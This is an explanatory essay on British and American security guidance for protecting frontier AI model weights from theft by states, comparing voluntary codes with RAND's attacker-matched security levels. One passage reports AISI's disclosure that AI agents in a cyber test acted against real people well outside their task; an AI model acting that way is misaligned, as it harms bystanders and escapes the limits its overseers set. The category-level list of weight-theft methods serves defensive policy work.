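# NPSA security guidance and the debate over protecting frontier AI from state actors

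## What NPSA and NCSC advise AI developers to do

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are the British government's main sources of security advice for companies, including AI developers. NPSA is part of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and advises on physical and personnel security, which covers who can enter a building, whom a company hires and what its staff can access. NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and advises on cyber security. The two often publish together, because a foreign service that cannot break into a network can try to recruit someone who already has a password. Officials call the combination of physical, personnel and cyber measures "protective security".

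Neither NPSA nor NCSC regulates AI developers. Developers have no legal duty to follow their advice and face no inspection or fine for ignoring it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests and researches the most capable models, is in a similar position. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on the goodwill of the "frontier" developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. People disagree about whether voluntary advice is enough for these companies, whose models a capable state would want to steal. The answer depends largely on what the advice contains and whom it was written for.

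### What a thief would take

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information from industry, defines weights as "the trained parameters that encode a model's capabilities". RAND, an American research organisation, uses almost the same definition.

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of money, but the resulting weights are files that anyone with the right access can copy. A state that obtained them, and had enough chips to run them, would have the model's abilities without paying for the training. The developer could not watch for misuse or cut off access, as it can with customers, and the state could retrain the model to drop its refusals. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) warns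 that thieves might take a model before its developer has applied important safeguards. It also counts training data, software, prompts and a developer's own assessments of its model's dangerous abilities among the assets that need protection.

British officials use "AI security" for at least three problems: theft from the companies that develop AI, attacks that people carry out with AI's help, and models that misbehave during testing. Much of what the government published in 2026 is about the attacks. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), told business leaders that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Misbehaviour in testing became public in August, when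 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people, well outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls with NCSC's help. The measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also dealt with AI-assisted attacks and loss of control, and included possible changes to a cyber security bill.

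The subject here is theft from AI developers, which overlaps with the problem of AI-assisted attacks. A stolen model could help its new owner attack others, and an AI agent working inside a company could weaken the defences around the model's weights. But the two problems need different remedies. A hospital worried about AI-assisted hackers has to patch its software, while a developer worried about theft has to limit which people and programs can copy the weights.

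### The threat as MI5 describes it

MI5 has warned British companies about this for years. In a 2022 joint address with the head of the FBI, the head of MI5 told people working on AI and other advanced technology that their know-how was probably "of material interest" to the Chinese Communist Party.

The warnings became more specific on 30 September 2026, when MI5 issued an Espionage Alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, which it said had "very strong ties" to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. According to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), MI5 counted more than 100 UK-based academics who had contributed to projects funded by the institute, on subjects including AI, cyber security, covert communications and steganography (hiding information inside other messages or objects). MI5 believed the institute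 existed mainly to fund research that would improve the ministry's espionage. It accepted that many of the academics had acted in good faith, but said anyone who continued would risk prosecution under the National Security Act 2023. China's embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

The alert is indirect evidence for AI developers, because it concerns research that academics did with Chinese funding and describes no theft of weights. But if MI5 is right, Chinese intelligence wants British AI expertise and will use a front to get it. A warning from June 2026 is more directly relevant to companies. The security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that Chinese spies were aggressively using online job platforms to recruit people with access to sensitive information. The embassy rejected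 that warning too, AsiaOne reported.

Two weeks after the academic alert, MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, gave his annual threat update. He told tech start-ups to "expect to be spied on by foreign actors" and to sort out their cyber security. *'Expect to be spied on'* (Koopman, 2026) also reported that he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which draws on AISI, NCSC and the National Crime Agency. McCallum's examples of AI threats mostly involved people using the technology to do harm, such as terrorists planning attacks with it.

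### From a start-up booklet to a code of practice

A founder who took McCallum's advice would probably start with *Secure Innovation*, a 2023 booklet from NPSA and NCSC for leaders of emerging-technology start-ups. The Five Eyes partners later adopted it. Their security chiefs, who met at a summit in Palo Alto, were already paying attention to the subject. LBC's *MI5 warns of sharp rise in foreign states trying to steal secrets* describes the British guidance for businesses that accompanied the summit's international advice.

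NPSA and NCSC give founders three reasons why a state might steal their technology: to catch up technically, to gain a military advantage, and to control or repress its own people. They acknowledge that a small company cannot protect everything, so they advise it to identify the assets it could not survive losing, put physical or virtual barriers around each one, and give access only to trusted people who need it. Somebody on the board should be responsible for security. The minimum IT protections are a firewall, antivirus software, strong passwords, two-step verification on important accounts, and prompt updates. Founders should check the backgrounds of investors and suppliers before sharing anything with them, and as the company grows they should screen recruits according to the risk of the role. They should also assume that somebody will eventually breach their defences, and plan how to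 respond.

The booklet's case studies are more useful to an AI company than its checklists. In one, a Chinese wind turbine maker recruited an employee of an American semiconductor company, who secretly copied source code. The American company lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs. In another, criminals tried to pay a Tesla employee to install malicious software at a factory, and failed because the employee reported them. An insider with legitimate access to model weights can copy them without defeating a firewall, just as with source code. But the booklet's measures suit a company with a few dozen staff and little money, and a frontier developer will have taken most of them long ago.

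The *Emerging processes* document had frontier developers as its intended readers. The UK government published it on 27 October 2023, days before it hosted the AI Safety Summit, as a menu of practices for what it called "a very small number of AI organisations". It was explicit that nobody should read the menu as policy that companies must enact, and it recommended no particular combination. The chapter on security repeatedly refers readers to NPSA and NCSC guidance and sets out eight practices:

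1. Strong cyber security across AI systems, their infrastructure and their supply chains.
2. Knowledge of the assets in the system, including training data and weights, and appropriate protection for them.
3. An up-to-date understanding of security risks among developers and system owners.
4. Plans for responding to incidents that involve AI, and training for the people who would respond.
5. Continuous monitoring of how systems behave, for signs of attack.
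6. Help for users in using the systems securely.
7. Protective security risk management across physical, personnel and cyber security.
8. Personnel controls against insider risk, the danger that someone with authorised access does harm, deliberately or not.

The entry on assets covers model weights but gives little detail. Developers should track their assets, control versions and be able to return to a known safe state after a compromise. Returning to that state would repair a model that an intruder had altered, but would do nothing about a stolen copy already in another country.

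The last two practices are the most methodical and reflect NPSA's specialism. In risk management, the company first lists its important assets and classifies them so that the most important get the most effort. It then identifies threats, including hostile states, assesses the risks by a recognised method and records them in a register. It uses the register to draw up a strategy that compares existing measures with a ranked list of risks. Where the measures fall short, someone with the authority decides whether to add more. The company then writes an implementation plan, and it reviews the whole process regularly and whenever the threat changes. A frontier developer would presumably put model weights at the top of the asset list and theft by a foreign intelligence service high in the register. Under this method, somebody senior would then have to compare that risk with the present defences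 and either pay to close the gap or accept it.

Under the guidance on insider risk, the board takes responsibility for security and talks regularly to the rest of the business. The company assesses how much harm someone in each role could do and screens people accordingly, including temporary staff and contractors. It trains everyone, enforces its rules consistently and gives people a clear way to report concerns. Monitoring continues throughout a person's career, since someone who was trustworthy on joining may later fall into debt, grow resentful or be approached by a recruiter. A separate chapter on information sharing suggests that developers may need to tell the security agencies directly what cyber defences they use while building a model, so that the agencies can look for weaknesses. This goes further than anything in the start-up booklet.

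In November 2023 NCSC and the American cyber security agency CISA led the publication of *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which 19 international partners endorsed. The guidelines cover the life of an AI system from design to updates. According to SecurityWeek's summary, the agencies advised providers to assess threats, secure their supply chains and infrastructure, protect the model continuously, monitor its behaviour and inputs, and prepare for incidents. The main audience is anyone who provides an AI system, whether they host the model themselves or access it through another company's interface. That includes banks with customer-service chatbots as well as frontier developers.

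The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) builds on the guidelines and has a similarly broad audience. Its 13 principles run from staff training to the disposal of old models and data. The code is voluntary, but it follows technical standards in using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several provisions would make theft harder. Developers shall keep an inventory of their assets, and shall do development work in separate environments where people have only the access they need. If they sell access to a model, they shall guard against attacks through that channel, for example by limiting how fast a customer can send queries, because an attacker can learn a lot about a model from its answers without access to the weights. One short provision covers the weights themselves. It says that where weights or training data could be confidential,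 "Developers shall put proportionate protections in place."

The government planned to submit the Code, with a guide to implementation, to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis of a global standard, and then to revise the British versions to match. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents supported the plan. Unlike a government web page, a standard gives customers something to write into contracts and auditors something to check companies against. It would still be a baseline for AI systems in general, and it would not create a legal duty by itself.

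### How much protection is enough

The four documents give developers a long list of subjects to attend to but very little guidance on how much protection is enough. They rely on the words "appropriate", "suitable" and "proportionate" without specifying what protection should be proportionate to. They mention hostile states as a threat, but they name no class of attacker that a developer's defences must withstand. One company might plan for criminals with off-the-shelf tools and another for an intelligence service prepared to spend years placing an employee, and both could claim to have put proportionate protections around their weights. RAND's security levels, which match grades of defence to grades of attacker, are an attempt to fill this gap.

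The documents recommend security testing but don't define what counts as a pass or a fail. *Emerging processes* recommends that developers evaluate how well their models resist theft, partly through red teaming, in which friendly experts play the attacker. Under the Code, developers should also use independent security testers. Neither document sets a date or a level of model capability by which stronger security must be in place. The UK government did encourage frontier companies to set risk thresholds and commit in advance to precautions at each one, but it listed how much security a model warrants during development among the questions that companies have to think through.

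Under the Code, organisations that deploy AI, including developers running their own models, may take into account the cost of a control and their own corporate risk tolerance. This is sensible for most business risks, because the company that accepts the risk also bears the loss. But if a foreign state steals a model's weights, much of the loss could fall on others, such as those the state uses the model against. A company could therefore follow the advice, weigh its own losses correctly, and still protect its weights less than the country would want.

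### Advice for frontier developers in particular

NPSA's web page *Artificial Intelligence and Protective Security*, last updated in June 2025, is mostly about how security staff can use AI, for instance to spot odd behaviour on a network, and how to resist adversaries who use it, rather than about the theft of models. The part on hiring matters to developers. Applicants can use generative AI to write a convincing CV, forge supporting documents and even supply answers during a remote interview, which makes it easier for a foreign intelligence service to place someone inside a company. NPSA refers organisations that build AI systems to the Code of Practice.

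A brief search in early December 2026 found no public guidance from NPSA or NCSC specifically on how frontier developers should protect their model weights from states, though the agencies may well give such advice in private. NCSC and AISI have jointly published advice for AI developers on public programmes for reporting ways around a model's safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies cautioned that a developer needs good basic security before it starts such a programme.

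The public work that comes closest to addressing the theft of frontier weights is a research programme that NCSC runs with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In January 2026 the partners were still asking industry and academics which defences could work in the large computing clusters where developers train and run models. The UK government listed eight areas of research. They include attestation, which is evidence that a machine is running only approved hardware settings, software and weights, and a form of digital rights management that would make weights harder to copy. The list also covers hardware that protects data even while a chip is working on it, and monitoring of the very fast links between chips, through which a thief might move weights out. Respondents had to state whether each technology was a concept, a prototype or ready to deploy, and how much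 it would reduce performance.

AISI has since begun to address frontier developers more directly. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which it published on 12 October 2026, argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now arise earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI offered to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

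## The case for voluntary advice, in Britain and the United States

AISI has no power to impose requirements on frontier developers, so it gives up little by promising not to seek any. But many people think advice is the better tool even for a government that could legislate. They argue that advice can be updated faster than law, encourages companies to share information, can be adapted to different firms and places less of a burden on small ones. Some of these arguments are stronger than others when applied to companies that need to protect model weights.

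The argument about speed is appealing in AI because the technology changes quickly. Tarre (2026), in *White House AI order draws fresh cybersecurity scrutiny*, quotes Jay Bavisi, head of the training company EC-Council, who asked whether companies would lead on AI governance themselves or wait for a rule "already obsolete by the time the ink dries". *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American free-market think tank AEI, favours industry standards "shaped by practitioners rather than regulators, and refined by experience rather than conjecture". AEI admits that this process is slower and messier than licensing. Its advantage comes later, when the standard has to change with the technology.

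AISI has the same sequence in mind. It published its October post, which draws on three years of testing models, three weeks after the Prime Minister committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. The post also warns that risks now arise during development, which shows the danger of fixing a rule too early, since a law based on a model's release date would do nothing about the theft of weights during training.

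Many security practices are old, though, and change slowly. *Foundational Security Practices*, a July 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, giving people and software the least access they need, and watching for unusual behaviour by staff. It also recommends requiring at least two administrators for security-critical tasks, which would prevent an employee recruited by a foreign service from carrying one out alone. The Forum acknowledges that most of these practices draw heavily on existing cyber security. Legislators could require encrypted storage or two-person control with little risk that either would soon be obsolete. The argument about speed is stronger for defences still in research, such as the hardware that NCSC and AISI were asking industry about in January.

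The brief is more precise than the British Code's "proportionate protections", which supports letting practitioners write the advice. But the Forum based the brief on its members' publications and comments from their security experts, so the companies were largely describing their own practices, and they did not name any class of attacker that those practices should defeat.

The Forum also says its recommendations "may not apply to all firms in all situations". A developer that trains models in its own data centre has different weak points from one that rents computers from a cloud provider, and advice can be adapted to such differences more easily than a statute can. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, took a similar view of British business in general, saying that the government could set standards, share intelligence and give guidance but could not make each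 organisation's decisions for it. The drawback of voluntary advice is that a company can also adapt it to fit its budget.

Developers may tell advisers more than they tell enforcers. A developer that finds an intruder near its weights needs help quickly, and it has less reason to hesitate before calling NCSC than before calling a body that could fine it for letting the intruder in. The government also benefits from the call. Jarvis said that officials had classified intelligence which industry could not replicate, while industry had speed and engineering talent that the government lacked. RAND includes this kind of exchange among its possible models for AI security, as self-regulation backed by government intelligence and expertise.

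Companies have cooperated voluntarily. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked with AISI and its American counterpart, which tested the safeguards on their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. However, a company gets free expert help with its product when it submits a model for testing, whereas admitting to a theft may frighten its customers and investors. Outsiders cannot see what developers tell NCSC in private, so it is hard to know whether the adviser does hear more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn that AISI's access to models before release has itself been under threat.

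The argument that regulation would hurt small firms is the weakest here, because a security rule could apply only to developers above some threshold, and a company with the money to train a frontier model can also pay to protect it. AEI fears that licensing would protect established companies and shut out new ones, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, which favours the British approach, mentions critics who find the European Union's AI Act burdensome. A start-up with thirty staff could struggle to pay for guards and specialised hardware, but a threshold could exempt it.

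### What American officials advise

American advice also comes largely from security agencies, though little of it is about protecting model weights from theft. In May 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, and several international partners, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, published guidance on securing the data used to train, test and run AI. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025) says the guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations and want to protect sensitive or proprietary data. A frontier developer could apply the advice to its training data, but would need other guidance to protect its weights.

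The White House addressed the subject more directly two months later, in *America's AI Action Plan*. It told defence, homeland security and intelligence officials, along with the Commerce Department's AI centre, to help leading developers protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. It also called for technical standards so that military and intelligence data centres could resist attacks by the most capable states. The plan offered private developers collaboration but set no standard for them to meet.

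President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lists protecting American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries" among its aims, but more of its text is about testing. Officials must develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

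Trump attached conditions on cyber security and insider risk to the access that developers give the government. He set no matching duty for the developers, who hold the weights for much longer. In October 2026 the cyber security agency CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI centre issued further guidance for frontier developers. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that this guidance is voluntary and concerns test environments, not theft by states.

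The British and American governments leave similar gaps on the theft of weights. Neither tells private developers what class of attacker they must withstand, and neither sends anyone to check. British advice is much more detailed on insiders. The Americans, unlike the British, have a capability threshold at which a model gets special attention, but a developer whose model crosses it does not have to improve its security. Illinois has gone further. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* explains that the state will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft from January 2027.

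### How voluntary the American approach is in practice

Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal analysis site, points out that he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority, and the order invokes none.

On 12 June, ten days after he signed it, officials used an authority they already had to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, as Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Commerce Department used export controls, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), and the models returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. On 26 June OpenAI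 confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration and said the arrangement should not become the long-term default.

Critics from different political camps dispute that the framework is voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes an involuntary approval system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it private. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. A developer deciding whether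 to take part therefore has no public text for judging how the government treats it.

The events of June weaken the argument that companies will confide in an adviser, at least in America. The Commerce Department, which used the export controls, also houses the AI centre that advises developers. A company that tells the centre something alarming about a model must consider what the rest of the department might do with the information. Defenders of voluntary advice could reply that this is why advisers should have no powers of their own, and NPSA and NCSC have none over AI developers.

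The pressure was also about who could use the models. None of the reported interventions made Anthropic or OpenAI guard its weights better, and export licensing does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. American developers can face compulsion over a model's release and still be free to decide how well to protect it beforehand.

### Whether outsiders can tell if a company has followed the advice

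Without penalties, advice has to work partly through customers, investors and insurers who prefer careful companies, and they need some way to tell which companies are careful. In his speech, Jarvis offered one for British business in general, a Cyber Resilience Pledge that he planned to launch in the summer of 2026. Signatories would make cyber security a board responsibility, join NCSC's early warning service and require a basic security certificate from suppliers. The government would list the signatories online, but readers could not tell from the list which of them had kept their promises. The promises are also modest for a company that expects a foreign state to attack it.

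The Frontier Model Forum recommends independent security audits even when no law requires them. One of its examples is SOC 3, an audit report on a company's controls that is short enough to publish. Such a report is better evidence than the company's own word, but the auditor tests the controls against general criteria, and a company could pass without being able to keep out an intelligence service.

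More thorough checks require giving outsiders more access to the model, which creates its own risks. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, studied these risks with Google's support. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on individual consultations and three online workshops with 39 experts, held between October and December 2025. The experts included engineers, evaluators and cyber security specialists, some of them from frontier developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts. The study covers companies and independent researchers who evaluate models whose weights the developer keeps private, but not government regulators. Most of the tests it discusses examine how a model behaves, but somebody checking how a company protects its weights would face many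 of the same obstacles.

Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access. At the lowest level, an evaluator can question the model and read its answers. At the middle level, the evaluator can see some of the model's internal workings and may be able to retrain it. The highest level includes access to the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents, some of which describe its security architecture. They rate how much each kind of access would help someone steal the model, reconstruct it, tamper with it or cause other harm.

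Permission to read the model's internals is the only kind of access rated "high" for theft, because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. Permission to ask the model questions is rated "medium", because an attacker who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. Permission to alter the model is the most dangerous kind of access overall. Stolen passwords, and accounts left open after an evaluation ends, add to the risk at every level.

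These ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and accept that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their findings about current practice are better supported. They found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. Developers decide case by case, expectations about security are inconsistent, and people use different terms for similar kinds of access. As a result, developers who fear leaks restrict access, and evaluators cannot get the information they need to evaluate the models well.

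The study proposes that developers, evaluators and policymakers first agree on terms and on which tests need which level of access, and then adopt common security practices. Accounts would expire automatically, evaluators would work in environments from which they could not export the weights, and developers would assess an evaluator's own security before granting access. Both sides would share information about incidents and use it to revise the risk ratings. The suggested precedent is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which helps technology companies coordinate against terrorist use of their services.

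Advocates of voluntary guidance can find support in this. If evaluators and developers lack common terms and safe ways of working together, a new law would not quickly supply them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out duties under the AI Act, commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues note that the meaning of this phrase is still ambiguous. Advocates can also argue that a detailed public account of a company's defences would help attackers. On this view, the best check is for NCSC or NPSA to examine a developer's defences privately and tell the board what to fix.

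A private check of that kind could improve security without customers hearing about it. But under a voluntary system, both the check and an independent audit need the developer's consent, and the companies with the worst defences have the most reason to refuse. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists statutory access to models and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British regulation. Outsiders can learn very little from a refusal while each company still negotiates its own terms of access, though a refusal would look suspicious if most frontier developers accepted thorough audits.

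## The case for security levels matched to state attackers

Even an auditor with access to a developer's systems needs a standard to judge the defences against, and "appropriate" is too vague to be one. Supporters of security levels want official advice to name the attacker that a defence must stop, so that boards, auditors and ministers can all ask whether that attacker could steal the weights.

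*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on secret tampering with AI models, recommends that NIST, the American standards agency, write voluntary security standards for frontier developers. One of its proposed levels is meant to stop the standard operations of foreign intelligence agencies, and a higher one is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Both levels come from RAND.

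### How RAND built its levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) looked only at how someone might steal, copy or imitate a frontier model's weights. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six national security officials and two specialists in insider threats. The rest were security specialists from industry and independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies. The researchers also searched public records for successful attacks.

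They ended up with 38 methods of attack in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing or guessing credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model from its answers
- eavesdropping, and reaching networks that have no outside connection
- physical intrusion
- compromising suppliers
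- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

A method qualified if the researchers found evidence that it had worked in the real world, or if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. It also qualified if several experts vouched for cases that were not public, so readers cannot check the evidence for a few of the more advanced methods.

Nevo and colleagues then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", or OC, and defined a security level (SL) to withstand each.

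| Attacker | People and time | Budget per operation | Examples | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, for days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for months, or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
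| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer is therefore much more likely to face an OC4 operation than an OC5 one, unless its weights are among a state's top targets.

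The experts rated each method's chance of success in a single operation against a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 defences, from 1 (at most 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Success meant getting closer to the weights, not necessarily getting them. OC5 attackers scored 5 on 20 of the 38 methods. Bribery and extortion scored 4 even for OC3. Getting an agent hired by the company scored 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. It is one of nine methods that only states have much chance of using.

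These scores are rounded summaries of opinion. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and they disagreed much more about states than about criminals. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, the public record understates the threat, and outsiders have little evidence to check the scores for OC5.

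The researchers assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it blocks, then adjusted the lists with the experts. A company can reach SL1 largely with standard commercial products. SL2 applies good industry practice everywhere but gives no real protection against insiders. At SL3 the company sharply reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. At SL4 it stops trusting ordinary software and hardware at critical points, because a state may have a stock of flaws in them that nobody else knows about. At SL5 it keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, or inside special tamper-proof hardware that did not yet exist. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer is meant to hold even if all the others fail.

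Nevo and colleagues offered these lists as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They also named eight urgent priorities for frontier companies:

- plan specifically against theft of the weights
- keep all copies in a few monitored systems
- cut the number of people with access
- make the remaining ways of using the weights harder to abuse for copying
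- run insider threat programmes
- build several layers of defence
- hire skilled outsiders to simulate attacks
- adopt confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it

In 2024 no item on this list was in full use across frontier companies, though the researchers thought most were feasible within about a year. They expected the defences needed against OC5 to take perhaps five years.

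### An engineer recruited by a foreign state

A foreign intelligence service might recruit an engineer who works with the weights, perhaps by paying off her debts or threatening her family. NPSA's steps on insider risk and the benchmarks from RAND (2024) largely overlap, but RAND's measures are more specific and become stricter with each level.

| | NPSA's steps | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
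| Vetting | Screen people according to the harm their role could do | Background checks for all staff; extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights | For direct access, checks like those on Americans who work with nuclear weapons | As SL4, plus bodyguards and counter-intelligence support for people with sensitive access |
| Noticing a problem | Train staff, give them a way to report concerns, and monitor throughout a career | Similar training and reporting, plus monitoring of every use of the weights | Occasional integrity tests; alerts for any unfamiliar behaviour | As SL4, and nobody works with the system alone |
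| Stopping a copy | Enforce the company's access rules consistently | Software that makes copying hard, even for authorised staff | Hardware that limits how much data can leave | An isolated network, with several people approving anything that leaves it |

NPSA's steps mostly aim to find the engineer before she acts, while RAND's measures also limit what she can take if nobody finds her. One option at SL3 limits each approved researcher to one gigabyte of output a month. If the model's weights fill a terabyte, an engineer who used her whole quota for theft would need about 83 years to copy them. RAND advises companies to assume that a compressed or partial copy a tenth of the size, or smaller, could be enough for a thief. A copy a tenth of the size would still take her more than eight years.

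The company can also use the levels to decide how much help to assume she has. SL3 covers an employee who acts alone or works for criminals. An intelligence service could give her technical advice and unknown software flaws, so by RAND's definitions the company would need at least SL4 to withstand her. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that outside specialists test the company's defences by attacking it with an employee's credentials, and at SL4 those specialists should have experience of foreign intelligence services. A company that aims for "proportionate" protection can run the same test, but it has no agreed way to decide how skilled the attackers should be.

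Both approaches leave a lot to judgement. RAND includes integrity tests at SL4 but admits that nobody knows how well they predict misconduct. It also cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of those cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to train colleagues to report concerns, but it suggests that in most cases they would have had nothing to report. For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 100 run their own code on them under output limits. Its experts disagreed strongly about such numbers. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the company cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

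Neither approach specifies which models need which level. RAND left that to companies and policymakers, because the answer depends on what a model can do and whether the same abilities are already available elsewhere. A company can use the two approaches together. At SL4, for example, RAND refers readers to NCSC's advice on insiders.

### Plans to reach SL5

A year later, Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, proposed a plan for the American government in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The paper argued that companies would not reach SL5 by themselves, because much of the harm from a compromised model falls on others and because a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not will fall behind them. He thought the security commitments that leading companies had published by then were far too weak.

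Nevo proposed a national effort lasting two to three years, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared operations. For example, federal research agencies would fund or work with AI and hardware companies to develop tamper-resistant hardware, and the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter as a foreign state might. Officials would study whether an SL5 data centre was feasible, build small pilots that could run models but not train them, and then build full-scale, government-owned facilities. The purpose was "optionality", meaning the country would have the tools to secure a model against the most capable states if it ever needed to, without having to use them all at once. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for starting early because developers cannot add security later, when new infrastructure takes years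 to build and chips cannot be redesigned quickly.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, has since begun to turn the level into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on what a developer must start years ahead to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, such as buildings, hardware and trained staff. The first draft appeared in March 2026, and the web version, updated on 4 June, lists 43 controls, or required measures, in 10 families. These controls add to a NIST catalogue that many high-security organisations already use. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the task force does not present this as their endorsement.

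Under the draft, a developer would train and study its most capable models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The computers that hold the weights would sit in a separate enclave inside a single building, behind a physical limit on how much data can flow out. This limit is supposed to prevent theft "even if other security measures fail". Staff would fall into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for those with more access to the weights. The task force wants developers to be able to put all these measures in place within six months of deciding to.

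The British government has been studying some of the same technology but has not set a security level for it to meet. In its call for information on secure AI infrastructure, which closed on 28 February 2026, it described the likely attackers as sophisticated and persistent but did not specify a class of attacker. It also asked which defences builders could add to existing data centres, who would buy them, and how much investment the threat justified. Officials evidently did not assume that developers would pay. They planned to use the answers to shape pilot projects, and a stated security level would give those pilots a clearer standard to meet.

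### Whether a company could withstand a top state

In 2024 RAND said that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and that nobody could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that builders could now use proven technologies to construct SL5 facilities for running models that a developer has already trained. Data would pass through one-way links, and engineers would prove mathematically that critical components behave as intended. But the facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves millions of customers over the internet could not move its whole business into one. RAND's next step is detailed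 design and prototyping, so its conclusion still rests on engineering analysis and has not been tested against real attacks.

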